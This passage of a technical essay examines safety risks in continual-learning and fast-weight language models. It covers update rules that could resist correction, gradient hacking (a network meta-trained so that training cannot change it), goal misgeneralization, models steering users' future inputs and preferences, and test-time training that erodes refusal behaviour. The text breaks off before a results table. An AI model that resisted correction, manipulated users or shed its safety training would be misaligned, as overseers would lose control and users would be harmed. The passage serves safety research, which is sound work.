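The most direct evidence for continual learning in the nested-learning paper comes from Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters. Behrouz and colleagues turned the feedforward blocks of these pretrained models into a continuum memory, starting from the existing weights, and then trained the models on another 15 billion tokens. They kept the original attention layers. These experiments therefore test memory that updates at several speeds and don't involve the self-modifying layer.

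In one set of tests, the models had to classify short texts while new classes kept arriving. Two datasets contain customer queries, sorted into 150 and 77 kinds of request, and the third contains Wikipedia descriptions in 70 categories. The adapted models were more accurate on all three than the same Llama models given the same extra training but using ordinary in-context learning. They also did better than elastic weight consolidation, which protects weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and InCA, which adds a separate learner outside the model.

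In another test, models learned Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with few speakers, from material in their context and then translated phrases into English. Models using ordinary in-context learning lost most of their gains when they learned the languages one after the other. A model with three additional memory levels nearly matched in-context learning's results on each language separately. On three tests of long documents, adding levels generally helped, and performance fell when the slowest block updated more often. This fits the idea that a model needs some weights that change slowly.

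Models trained from scratch use both halves of Hope. With 1.3 billion parameters, Hope averaged 58.0% on reasoning tasks, compared with 56.8% for Titans. When several items were hidden in a text of 16,000 tokens, Hope retrieved the right one 14.8% of the time, Titans 8.2%, and a Transformer 61.4%. None of these tests covers a model that rewrites its own update rule over months of use, which is the case that matters most for safety.

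### Steering later learning

Self-generated targets let earlier text influence how a system learns from later text. Suppose two copies of a *VisionHOPE*-style memory receive the same correction after different histories. In one copy, G has left the correction's input unchanged, and the write-rate memory gives it a score of 4. In the other, G has halved the input, so the score is 2. Peng and colleagues' formula converts these scores to write rates of about 0.10 and 0.05, before any cap, so the second copy tends to learn less from the same correction. In Titans, a different history can change the error that the memory corrects, but the gates always treat the same representation the same way.

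In the linear version, though, the halving would also affect the value and the stored content that the memory returns for that input, because one G applies to everything. The system therefore can't reduce its learning from one kind of input without changing the rest of its processing. The original Hope is less constrained, since its two-layer memories can change in different ways.

Steering in this sense doesn't require a goal. Hope computes each target in a single pass, without comparing what different targets would lead it to learn. If its updates tend to have a particular effect on later learning, the outer loop probably selected for that effect. It can do so because it computes how each self-modification affects predictions later in the training sequence. In the forgetting experiments, for example, Irie and colleagues got a rule that protected earlier learning when they scored earlier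 tasks again at the end, and a rule that erased it when they left that score out. Whether an outer loop could also favor a rule that resists correction, as some models resist further training, depends on what it rewards.

The outer loop sets the initial rule but, as with Titans' gates, does not evaluate behavior beyond the length of its training sequences. In Hope, the rule keeps changing past that point, and small effects that were harmless in training could build up. Testers could look for this buildup by inserting the same correction after many different texts and recording the write rate and the size of the resulting change. In the current self-modifying layer, resetting the memories restores the tested rule.

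The nested continuum memory weakens that assurance. A slower block learns the starting state of a faster one and can keep doing so after release, in which case part of the outer loop continues on text that the developers did not choose. The loss may still be next-token error, but a reset would return the faster block to the starting state the slower block has since learned, not the one that testers examined. To recover the tested version, an operator would have to restore the slower blocks as well, losing any useful knowledge they had gained.

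## Whether a learned rule can aim at something other than its training target

Irie and colleagues' experiments on forgetting fit the simple expectation that a learned rule does whatever the outer loss rewards. *Risks from Learned Optimization* uses "inner alignment" for the harder problem of what objective a learned optimizer will have and how to align it. For an update rule, this worry covers three claims that are easy to confuse. First, an inner objective may differ from the outer one because the difference improves the outer score, which researchers have shown in several small systems. Second, a rule that served the outer target in training may stop serving it in new conditions, and there is one clear case of this and many ambiguous ones. Third, a learner may shape its own updates so that later training fails to correct it, which was demonstrated in a network that its maker had trained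 to do so.

### Aims that differ because the difference helps

Designers normally give a reinforcement learning agent the same reward they use to judge it. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) argues that an agent with limited abilities often does better by the designer's standard if it pursues a different reward.

Their agent was a simulated bird in a world of nine squares with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor. When the bird ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two. The designers cared only about the number of worms eaten. In one experiment the bird could not see the worm from a distance, and it kept no record of which corridors it had already checked. Sorg and colleagues searched for the best internal reward of the form

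b₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b₂ × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The best weights were b₁ = 0.147 and b₂ = 0.989, so this reward valued novelty almost seven times as highly as food. It led the bird to eat 0.0745 worms per step. A bird rewarded only for eating managed 0.0000086, far fewer than the 0.0060 it would have eaten by moving at random. An agent that remembered which corridors it had searched reached 0.1153.

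In another experiment the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. An internal reward for novelty helped most at intermediate depths. With eight steps of planning, enough to reach the worm from anywhere, the plain food reward was already optimal. The internal reward therefore makes up for a specific weakness, and it could do harm if that weakness disappeared. With the weights above, repeating an action last taken ten steps ago earns about 0.89, while eating earns 0.147 by itself. A bird that kept this reward after gaining full sight of the worm would still have a reason to keep moving through the corridors. Sorg and colleagues didn't test that case, since they chose a new reward for each planning depth. They did find that rewards transferred well between two worlds where the bird's model of its surroundings was inadequate. A reward tuned in the first world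 scored 0.0782 in the second, where the best reward scored 0.0806 and the plain food reward scored 0.0335.

In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), Zheng, Oh and colleagues replaced this search over a few numbers with two loops like those of a fast-weight model. In the inner loop, the agent's weights W change to increase an intrinsic reward, which a recurrent network computes from everything that has happened in the agent's lifetime. In the outer loop, the reward network's weights θ change to increase the real reward collected over the whole lifetime. Every lifetime starts with random W, so only the learned reward carries knowledge from one lifetime to the next.

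The researchers then examined what the learned reward tracked in several grid worlds. When a hidden goal stayed in one place throughout a lifetime, the reward led the agent to explore unvisited squares until it found the goal, and then to go straight there. In another world, object A could be good or bad, B was never good and C was never bad. The reward led the agent to avoid B, try A and C, and then favor whichever of the two had turned out better. A third world had a key that gave no reward but opened boxes with rewards inside. Agents trained on the real reward never learned to open a box, while the learned reward led to nearly optimal exploration.

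In one world, the values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward began to penalize the agent for choosing the object that was still best. The agent's choices became less predictable, and it adapted faster after the swap. During those few episodes the inner objective opposed the outer one, and the outer loop had selected for this because it increased the total reward over the agent's lifetime.

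I think it's fair to say that this reward gives the agent an aim. The reward still worked when the researchers reversed the effects of the agent's movement actions, and when they trained the agent with a different learning algorithm. Memorized actions would have failed the reversal test, as the policies learned by two other methods did.

### Predictions whose meaning nobody set

Zheng and colleagues decided in advance that the inner signal would be a reward. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) specified less. Each agent output action probabilities and a list of 30 numbers, and a learned rule produced targets for both. Updates to the agent's weights moved its outputs toward those targets, while the outer loop adjusted the rule to increase reward. Nothing in the code specified what the 30 numbers should predict, and they could not affect the agent's actions until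 the outer loop produced a rule that used them.

After training in toy worlds, some of the numbers were high near rewarding places and spread outwards from them. They encoded something close to a value function, the field's standard estimate of future reward. A version in which the researchers supplied a ready-made value function did much worse in the training worlds, so the freedom to choose the target was useful even though the outer loop ended up with something close to a value function.

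Oh et al. (2025) scaled up the approach at Google DeepMind and published the result, DiscoRL, in *Nature*. A network replaces the handwritten loss function, and many agents share it while each learns in its own environment. One version of the rule, Disco57, was discovered using 57 Atari games, and another, Disco103, using 103 environments. DiscoRL matched or beat leading handmade algorithms on several benchmarks, including some not used to discover it. The agents' extra predictions again had no preset meaning, but they came to track upcoming large rewards and future policy entropy, which is how undecided the agent will be when it chooses later actions.

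DiscoRL's rule trains agents to predict their own indecision, which no game rewards, so the agents' training target differs from the outer target. The outer loop is similarly free to shape the learned value projection θ_V in a test-time training layer. But an agent can get better at predicting its indecision without acting to increase or reduce it, so DiscoRL is weaker evidence about aims than the learned rewards are.

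It is well established, though mostly in small agents and simple environments, that an inner objective can usefully differ from the outer one. Titans and most test-time training layers have such a difference by design. TTT-E2E's small gain from using one loss in both loops suggests that the difference isn't always an advantage. In all these cases, the outer loop keeps a difference only if it helps under the training conditions.

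### Failure outside the training range

A rule that does badly in new conditions may have the wrong aim, or it may just work poorly there. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls incompetent behavior in new conditions capability misgeneralization. In goal misgeneralization, the system is still competent but advances a goal its designers did not intend.

Learned optimizers have failed in many cases, and most of these failures look like a lack of ability. *VeLO* (2022) introduced a small network that takes in gradients and outputs weight changes, replacing handwritten optimizers such as Adam. Its developers reported that it trained models much faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on a suite of 83 tasks. In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) reported that meta-training VeLO took more than 4,000 months of computing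 on a TPU, Google's AI chip, and tested it on four tasks from an industry benchmark.

Users have to set the number of training steps for VeLO in advance, and this setting could determine whether it reached the training target. When set to the full length of the run, VeLO reached the target on a task with molecule graphs but missed it on one about advertising clicks. When set to 75% of that length, it missed the target on the molecule task but reached it on the advertising task. After a fixed number of steps, its training loss on the molecule task was the lowest of six optimizers, at 0.0153 compared with 0.0165 for Adam. On ImageNet, its training loss was 0.1046, more than twice Adam's 0.0470.

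VeLO had the lowest loss of the six optimizers on new ImageNet pictures, although its outer loop had rewarded only low training loss. Optimizers that fit the training data less closely often generalize better for ordinary reasons, so this result need not mean that VeLO had an unintended aim of finding general solutions over close fits. VeLO also showed no such advantage on the click task or on a task with MRI scans. Rezk and colleagues attribute the overall result partly to weak comparisons in the original work and partly to test tasks that resembled the training tasks less.

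Recent tests of Disco103 gave similarly mixed results. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, used it to train small agents on six tasks, with far less experience than in the original Atari tests. It fell behind DQN, an older handmade algorithm, on four of the tasks and beat it on the Atari games Qbert and Seaquest. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, used Disco103 to train one member of a pair while its partner was also learning. In short navigation runs, the pair's score rose by 1.07 during training. But when they put the trained agent back with the untrained version of its partner, the score was 0.12 lower than before training, because the partner's improvement had hidden the agent's decline. In runs eight times as long, Disco103 overtook a standard method, both with the original partner and with unfamiliar ones.

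Disco103 also keeps an internal state that builds up as an agent learns. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) tested how this state affects performance in Catch, a simple game, by multiplying all the rewards by a constant. Scores ranged from 0 for random play to 1 for the best possible play. The rule kept scores above 0.8 for constants from 0.001 to 1,000, but only from 1 to 1,000 when Luo reset the state to zero after every update. Luo then gave new agents with tiny rewards a state taken from an agent with huge ones. They scored 0.53 if the state could keep changing, and 0.02 if Luo restored it after every update. With a state from an agent whose rewards matched theirs, they scored about 0.9 either way. A mismatched state can therefore make a learned rule perform much worse, though less so if the state can keep changing. All of these tests measure performance, so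 they don't show that the rule was competently pursuing a goal other than its training target.

### When training runs are too short

Some failures fall between incompetence and a wrong aim, because the rule does exactly what training favored but over the wrong length of time. The earlier stream that jumps at random between 1 and 3 gives a simple case. One fast weight starts at 0 and forecasts the next value. After t updates with write rate η, its expected squared error is

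1 + 4(1 − η)²ᵗ + η/(2 − η) × (1 − (1 − η)²ᵗ)

The 1 is noise that no forecast can remove. The middle term is the error left over from the bad starting point, and the last term is the jitter from reacting to every new value. An outer loop that scores the forecast after one update will select η = 0.8, which gives an error of 1.80, compared with 4.25 for η = 0.1. After 50 updates, η = 0.8 has the larger error, at 1.67 compared with 1.05 for η = 0.1. Researchers call this short-horizon bias. It is hard to avoid because taking gradients through long runs of updates uses so much memory and computation.

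Zheng and colleagues ran into this problem in their work on learned rewards. A lifetime could include thousands of updates, so they computed gradients through only a limited number and trained another network to estimate the rest of the lifetime's reward. When they scored the reward network by single episodes instead, it did worse in three of their environments. Trying an unfamiliar object may end an episode with a loss, so an outer loop that scores only one episode penalizes exploration that would increase reward in later ones.

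Gaspard suspects a related weakness in his own learned rule, which he trained on randomly generated games lasting 128 steps, with a reward at every step. In the Acrobot task, an agent has to build up momentum before it can reach its goal. After 500,000 steps, agents using his rule still almost never reached it, though four out of five had learned to by 4 million steps. A Titans model is in a similar position when it processes texts much longer than its training sequences.

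### Agents that followed a bad partner

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a clearer case of a learner with the wrong target. An agent had to visit several locations in an order it didn't know in advance. It could observe its rewards, which were positive for each correct visit and negative for each wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order sometimes moved around the same world, then disappeared partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner, remember the order, and continue alone.

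The researchers tested the agent with partners that behaved differently, including one that visited the locations in the worst possible order and never disappeared. The agent kept following this partner and did far worse than an agent moving at random. The penalties it observed contained enough information to show that it was going to the wrong places.

This meets the definition of goal misgeneralization, since following a moving partner takes skill and the agent kept that skill after the change. It is also directly relevant to learned update rules, because the agent had learned how to learn an order within one episode. It did this by relying on the partner and neglecting the rewards. In training, following either one led to the same behavior, as with the red objects and the doors in the maze example, so high scores could not reveal which one the agent would rely on. The designers had also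 trained the agent to predict the partner's relative position, which may have made following easier to learn. However, they had not rewarded it for following, and nobody had built the agent to demonstrate this failure.

A fast-weight memory could fail in a similar way. Suppose the last date mentioned for a meeting in the training texts was nearly always correct. The outer loop would favor gates that let a newly mentioned date overwrite the previous one. If a user then pasted an old email at the end of a conversation, the memory would replace the right date with an outdated one, and the inner loss would fall as it did so. The nearest published evidence is mild and comes from the Transformers of von Oswald's group, which kept fitting successors after the task had changed.

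*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* suggests a way to distinguish incompetence from pursuit of the wrong goal. If an agent plans with a poor model of the world, a better model should reduce its mistakes, but if it plans with the wrong reward, a better model may help it pursue the wrong goal more effectively. Researchers could run a comparable test on MesaNet by varying its number of solver steps. If extra steps improved its answers in an unfamiliar setting, the layer had been solving its inner problem badly. If they made the answers worse, the inner problem itself would probably be wrong for that setting. Researchers would have to train the model with varying numbers of steps, because otherwise a departure from the number used in training could explain either result.

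### Updates that resist correction

More worryingly, a model might influence its own training. The post *Gradient hacking* uses its title to mean a model purposefully acting so that gradient descent changes it in a particular way. Hubinger and colleagues had mentioned the idea in a 2019 footnote. A model with its own objective might make itself brittle, so that its performance drops whenever training alters that objective. Training would then leave the objective unchanged.

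Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* explains why gradient descent should normally prevent a harmful circuit from protecting itself during training. Descent adjusts each weight according to its own effect on the loss, so it weakens each part of the circuit separately. In a minimal example, the loss is (u − 1)² + h², where u does useful work and h is the strength of the harmful circuit. The gradient for h is 2h whatever the value of u, so each small step weakens the circuit while the useful part improves. The circuit therefore can't survive just because the rest of the network performs well. Optimizers that find some direction that lowers the loss, rather than the steepest one, are easier to exploit in this way.

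The argument has exceptions. If the same weights do both useful and harmful work, gradient descent may keep them because removing them would raise the loss overall. Conjecture also notes that a gradient hacker is easy to construct if something prevents the gradient from changing its circuitry.

Pope (2021), in *Meta learning to gradient hack*, used an outer loop to find such a shield. He wanted starting weights for a small network that would output 1 for every input and go on doing so after training tried to teach it the function sin(x). Each round of meta-training had three steps:

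1. Train the network on sin(x) for between 70 and 120 steps.
2. Measure how far its output has moved from 1.
3. Send the gradient of that error back through the whole training run to the starting weights.

The output of a network with random starting weights began to bend towards the sine curve within 10 steps. After 100,000 rounds of meta-training, the output stayed flat. Pope then retrained the network for 10,000 steps with a learning rate 10,000 times as high, and separately tried other training methods, but the network still did not learn the curve.

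The protected network's output began at about 1.68 and drifted down to about 1 over 70 steps. Pope trained with absolute error, whose gradient for a constant added to the output is 1 as long as the output is above the curve. At a learning rate of 0.01, 70 steps therefore lower the output by 0.70, from 1.68 to 0.98. Meta-training could not stop the correction from changing this constant, so it produced a starting value from which the correction would bring the network to the desired answer. This is a small case of a learner set up so that its own updates bring it to a target other than the one they are computed from.

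Pope first attributed the network's resistance to training to very large weights, then found that the last hidden layer was sending only zeros to the output. Each unit in this network outputs its input if that input is positive, and zero otherwise. If the input is always negative, a small change to the weights behind it has no effect on the output, so their gradient is zero. A commenter pointed out that such a unit is also useless, because it transmits no information. This mechanism can therefore protect only parts of a network that do nothing, or a network that computes a constant. Pope began the reverse experiment, in which a network that models sin(x) would resist learning a constant, but the discussion contains no result from it.

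The same commenter said that units with two flat regions, such as sigmoids, would be more interesting because each could transmit one bit while remaining protected, but that nobody used them any more. Today's fast-weight layers use them as gates. In Gated DeltaNet the write rate is η = σ(z), where z is a learned score for the token. At z = −10, η is about 0.000045 and the gate is almost closed. If a token with this score carries a correction, repeating it 1,000 times removes only about 4% of the error in memory. Updates made during use cannot open the gate, because they don't change the slow weights that compute z. Further training can change those weights, but the gradient that reaches them is tiny, because the slope of σ at this point is about 5,500 times smaller than at its steepest. Many training methods rescale small gradients, which would weaken this protection.

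Hope is more complicated because the memory that produces its write rates also changes during use. A correction that gets a write rate near zero could get a higher one later. However, the same write rate controls the update to every memory, including the one that produces write rates. A correction with a write rate near zero can therefore do very little to raise that rate, and the change would have to come from other text.

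Most tokens don't require a strong write, so a nearly closed gate is not evidence of a purpose. Something in training would also have to favor closing the gate to corrections. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* shows how ordinary training might create such a pressure. The researchers first fine-tuned models on data in which random strings served as tags, one for reliable statements and another for unreliable ones. In a second round of fine-tuning, the models absorbed new statements more strongly if they carried the reliable tag, even though the training had no explicit outer loop that scored the effect of later updates. One proposed explanation is that the first round had aligned the gradients of reliable statements with those of the questions that depended on them, but the researchers remain unsure.

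The models in that experiment learned which updates to give more weight, and nothing suggests that they protected a goal. But the same process could produce a rule that discounts legitimate corrections, if the training data contained many bad corrections that looked similar. None of these experiments tested a memory like those in Titans or Hope, and Pope's result shows only that resistance is possible when the outer loss rewards it.

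A direct test on a fast-weight model would take fairly little compute. Researchers could train two copies of a small model on texts that differ only in how often a stated correction is right, then give both copies the same true correction and compare their write rates. A lower write rate in the copy trained on mostly false corrections would, by itself, be sensible learning. It would be worrying if that copy kept ignoring corrections after repeated evidence, within one context, that they were now true.

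## Whether meta-training rewards changing the data to come

An outer loop can also favor an unwanted update rule when the model influences its own future inputs. Suppose an assistant can reply to a user's question in two ways. Reply A has a loss of 1, and the user's next question adds a loss of 1. Reply B has a loss of 1.5, but the next question adds only 0.2. Training that scores each step separately favors A because its immediate loss is lower. If an outer loop scores the sum of the losses instead, B is better, with a total of 1.7 compared to 2, so the outer loop selects update rules that lead the model towards replies like B.

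Whether this is bad depends on why the next question is easier, but the total is 1.7 whatever the reason. B might be a patient explanation that leaves the user with only a small point to clear up, or it might be so discouraging that the user gives up on hard questions and asks an easy one.

An outer loop rewards changing the data to come only if the outer loss gives credit for results that arrive after the step and the model's outputs affect its later inputs. The amount of credit matters too. If the later loss counts for less than 0.625 of the present one, A wins again.

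### Fixed text and live streams

Meta-training on fixed text fails the second condition. The two cases differ by one link in a chain:

live stream: update rule → W → output → next input → later loss

fixed text: update rule → W → later loss

A model's predictions do not change the next token of a training document. A Titans or test-time training model can still learn to give up some accuracy now for more accuracy later, but only by storing something useful, which is the purpose of a memory. TTT-E2E trains on its own text when it writes at length, but its outer loop measured loss only on human-written documents. Once people use such a model, its answers affect what they type next, so it may change its future inputs, but its meta-training did not select it for doing so.

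Meta-training by reinforcement learning on interactive streams can meet both conditions. The outer loop only has to favor rules that end up with lower total losses, which doesn't require a model of the user. A company could even meet the first condition manually by releasing several versions of an assistant and keeping the one that scored best after a month, because each version would be scored on users it had already influenced.

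### Two small tests

The main experiments on this problem, reported by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, involve very simple learners. (An earlier version, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, appeared at a 2019 workshop.) Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own behavior. The paper calls an incentive "present" if acting on it would improve the score, and "hidden" if the learner would not learn to act on it even with plenty of capacity and training. In the two-choice example, step-by-step scoring hides the incentive to choose B. Krueger and colleagues asked whether adding an outer loop would reveal such an incentive when the loss stayed the same.

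In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers, both with mean 0, so the best single-step prediction is 0 for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number has no variance in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the second number. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, a learner that makes this prediction every round lowers its expected total squared error per round from 2 to about 1.25, starting in the second round.

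The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues set the learning algorithm to maximize only the current round's reward, so they intended the agent to defect and count cooperation as failure.

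Ordinary learners passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many learners failed with this outer loop, especially in large populations with frequent replacement.

Cooperation also appeared when the outer loop compared learners after every step, using only that step's reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest this is because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step earlier and so earns 0, while a habitual defector earns −0.5. So the first condition covers more than rewards summed over time, since a single step's reward can also reflect earlier choices. With a different outer loop, which adjusted the agent by policy gradients on summed rewards, cooperation appeared only if the sum covered more than one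 step.

An outer loop isn't necessary either. Q-learning, which here keeps an average reward for each action, settled on mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs even though it gave future rewards no weight. Its averages were misleading in the same way, because most of its experience of cooperating came just after it had cooperated. In these runs, the agent started with one artificial memory of a penalty for defecting. Without that memory, it always learned to defect.

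These tests are good evidence that an outer loop can undo a learner's short-sightedness. They are weaker evidence about learned update rules, because population-based training copies the learners' weights as well as adjusting their learning rates, so it can spread far-sighted behavior directly without finding an update rule that produces it.

### A simulated news feed

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small network predicts which article a user will click and shows it at the top. Showing a user a type of article always makes that type of user more interested in it, and users who like what they see come back more often. The recommender can therefore improve its accuracy by learning users' tastes, by making those tastes more predictable, or by filling the audience with users who are easy to predict.

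The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, with and without population-based training every ten steps. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, the audience and its interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience was typically a single type of user.

An accurate recommender shows people the same topics again and again, so higher accuracy alone would cause some extra drift. Krueger and colleagues therefore also compared drift at equal accuracy. Population-based training caused more drift above 60% accuracy and less below it, which suggests that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive. The researchers built the drift into the simulation, which they call an extremely crude picture of reality. The pattern also depended on loyalty changing faster than interests. The result shows that an outer loop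 can speed up such drift, but it gives little evidence of how much drift real recommenders cause.

### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. Several learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and they swap copies at every step. If a learner makes its environment easier, the benefit goes to the next learner placed there.

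With swapping, each assistant in the two-choice example would get its next question from another assistant's user. Choosing A would then lower an assistant's loss by 0.5 whatever the others do, so an outer loop that ranks assistants individually selects A. Each assistant ends up with a loss of 2, although the loss would be 1.7 if all chose B. An outer loop that scored the group as a whole would still select B, so swapping removes the incentive to influence later data only when assistants are scored individually.

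In the two small tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level of ordinary learners. The main exception was a population of ten with replacement after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping also prevented the Q-learning failures, but it had no significant effect on drift in the recommender with population-based training. The copies of the audience grew apart, so swapping kept giving a learner users who needed different recommendations. An assistant meant to learn one person's habits over months would have a similar problem, because moving it to another user would defeat its purpose.

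Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, reran the recommender simulation 100 times. They found that swapping reduced drift at first by slowing learning, but later made the recommenders more accurate and led to more drift in the end. They also point out that swapping only weakens the incentive, because each learner eventually returns to an environment it has already influenced.

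Their alternative is to specify what the system should not manipulate to improve its score, such as users' preferences, and to leave the effects of any such manipulation out of the score. In the recommender, the outer loop scored each system as if preferences had stayed at their starting point, or had changed as they would under random recommendations. This reduced drift without meaningfully lowering accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. In the two-choice example, the later loss would be fixed at 1 whichever reply the assistant gave, so A would win with a total loss of 2, against 2.5 for the other reply.

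Some drift remained, since even random recommendations change users' interests in this simulation. Removing a reward for an effect doesn't prevent the effect. If the articles a user finds most interesting are also radicalizing, a recommender will radicalize the user even with no incentive to do so. The method also requires an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone cannot provide this estimate for effects over several steps, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions.

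### Adaptation rules learned across episodes

Several recent projects meet the first condition by training language agents to improve over repeated attempts. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on rewards summed over three attempts at the same task. After each failed attempt, the agent writes a reflection that it can read during the next one. Each attempt counts 0.6 times as much as the one before. If B's saving recurred in both later attempts, this weighting would favor B by 1.69 to 1.96.

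However, this agent cannot make later attempts easier by changing its surroundings, because every attempt starts from the same initial state and only the agent's own records carry over. Within an attempt, its actions affect what it sees next, as in any reinforcement learning, so it meets the second condition only partly.

The same is true of the system in *Meta-TTL* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Its learned rule is text that one model follows when rewriting another model's instructions between episodes. The outer loop searches for better versions of this text and gives later episodes more weight. With three episodes weighted 1, 2 and 3, scoring 0.5 lower in the first raises the weighted total if it leads to a gain of more than 0.1 in each of the others. With equal weights, the gain would have to exceed 0.25. The environment again resets after each episode, but one benchmark consists of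 customer-service conversations, where the agent's messages can influence what the customer writes next within an episode.

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) also trains a model across episodes. On unseen mazes, the model succeeded in 55% of third attempts, 33 percentage points more than the base model. Its later attempts improve because of the history in its context window. *Learning to Self-Evolve* (2026) fails the first condition because it trains a model to revise a prompt and rewards only the immediate improvement. Its researchers considered rewarding many rounds together but judged this too demanding. In use, the model still revises the prompt many times in a row.

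Resets protect these systems roughly as swapping was meant to, because the agent's influence on its surroundings ends with the episode. Some training deliberately removes that protection. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) had one agent try to alter how another learned over repeated games. The games were small, but the shaping agent used the same ability to exploit opponents in competitive ones and to guide partners towards mutual benefit in cooperative ones. Its later inputs come from a learner it has influenced, so this system meets both conditions.

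People don't reset between conversations either. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a system trained to satisfy one person could gradually shift that person's preferences in commercially useful directions. This warning is an argument rather than an experimental result. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that many jobs involve tasks lasting weeks, which could add pressure on agents to plan for distant consequences.

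Simulated users are one way to study the risk before release. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes models trained on feedback from simulated users, some of whom also sent follow-up messages. It concedes that this feedback isn't representative of users in general, but argues that the risk is real if even a small minority rewards harmful behavior. The experiments use ordinary training. A direct test of learned update rules would give the simulated users a memory of earlier sessions and have the outer loop sum rewards across those sessions.

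### When changing the data is the job

A good tutor should change what a pupil asks next. If training scores a tutor one step at a time, with a penalty of 1 for giving the answer and 1.5 for explaining the method, the tutor learns to give answers. Krueger and colleagues make a similar point about a system that warns drivers of collisions. If it works as intended, there are fewer collisions for it to predict. Crediting actions for their later effects also improves performance. The agents that Jiang and colleagues trained across attempts outperformed agents trained on single attempts by 11, 14 and 19 percentage points on two puzzles and a shopping task.

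Making every learner short-sighted would therefore give up a lot. The path-specific remedy has the same drawback if designers apply it too broadly, because holding the loss on the pupil's next question constant also removes the reward for teaching. Designers would have to separate the pupil's knowledge, which the tutor should change, from the pupil's willingness to ask hard questions, which it should leave alone or encourage. Farquhar and colleagues made a similar distinction for the recommender, which was rewarded for earning users' loyalty but not for changing their preferences.

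*MONA* (2025) suggests getting the foresight from an overseer instead. Training optimizes only the immediate reward, which includes the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. With a bonus of more than 0.5, a good explanation would earn more reward than the bare answer. A discouraging reply would get no bonus, even if it led to easier questions. The overseer must be able to distinguish a good explanation from a discouraging reply, but this is easier than detecting a strategy spread over many steps.

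For a tutor, designers could also set an exam whose questions the tutor cannot influence. If the later loss is measured on a hard exam question, a real explanation still gives a total loss of 1.7, while a discouraging reply gives 2.5 because the pupil has learned nothing. The outer loop can then reward long-term teaching without rewarding the tutor for making the pupil's questions easier. This requires someone to write the exam in advance, which is feasible for algebra but much harder for a personal assistant, because the user's wishes define success and the assistant may have changed them.

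## Whether safety training constrains the inner update rule

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model to refuse harmful requests. This safety training mostly uses short examples. The model answers a request, and gradient descent changes the slow weights according to how good the answer was. In a fast-weight model, the answer also depends on what the model has just written to W, so safety training shapes the update rule only if its gradient passes through those writes.

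### The path of the gradient

Take a single fast weight with k = q = 1. After one write, the memory returns

W₁ = (1 − η)W₀ + ηv

Suppose that raising this number makes the model more likely to refuse and so lowers the safety loss. By the chain rule, the gradient of that loss is proportional to 1 − η for the starting weight W₀, to η for the value v, and to v − W₀ for the write rate η. With η = 0.1, the gradient for W₀ is nine times as large as the gradient for v. The gradient for η is zero if the memory already holds v, because changing the write rate would then have no effect.

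The gradient passes through v and η into the slow weights that compute them. A developer who post-trains Titans or a test-time training layer with the writes running therefore also trains the update rule, with no extra step.

Developers can easily cut off part of this path. Post-training often uses LoRA, which saves memory by freezing a model's weights and training small matrices added to chosen layers. If the developer doesn't add any to the projections for keys, values and gates, those projections keep their pretrained weights. The gates may still behave differently, because safety training has changed the earlier layers that supply their input. A developer who saves memory by treating W as a constant when computing gradients cuts the path through the writes completely.

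Short examples can have the same effect. TTT-E2E takes an inner step about every 1,000 tokens, so a 300-token example ends before the first step. Post-training on such examples would adjust the starting weights as if they would stay fixed. The slower blocks of Hope's continuum memory have the same problem, since a block that updates every 1,000 tokens never updates within a 300-token example.

Even if every training example includes some writes, it may include too few. With η = 0.1, W₀'s contribution falls to 59% of its original strength after five writes to the same address and to 0.5% after 50. If post-training stores part of the refusal behavior in W₀, a long document can overwrite it. Forgetting gates tuned on short examples can also erase a safety instruction over a long document.

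Much of the refusal behavior may be in parts of the model that don't change. During use, Titans updates only its memory, so the rest of the network could keep refusing unless the altered memory overrides it. How often this override would happen has to be tested, and the closest evidence comes from models without fast-weight layers.

### Ordinary models that adapt to each prompt

In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) tested seven open-weight models that their developers had trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. For each of 50 harmful requests, the researchers took one to ten gradient steps on the model's weights, sampled ten answers, and then restored the original weights. In the simplest condition, the steps only trained the model to predict the words of the request, so the training data contained no harmful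 answers.

The table gives the percentage of requests for which at least one of the ten answers was harmful, when the steps used LoRA.

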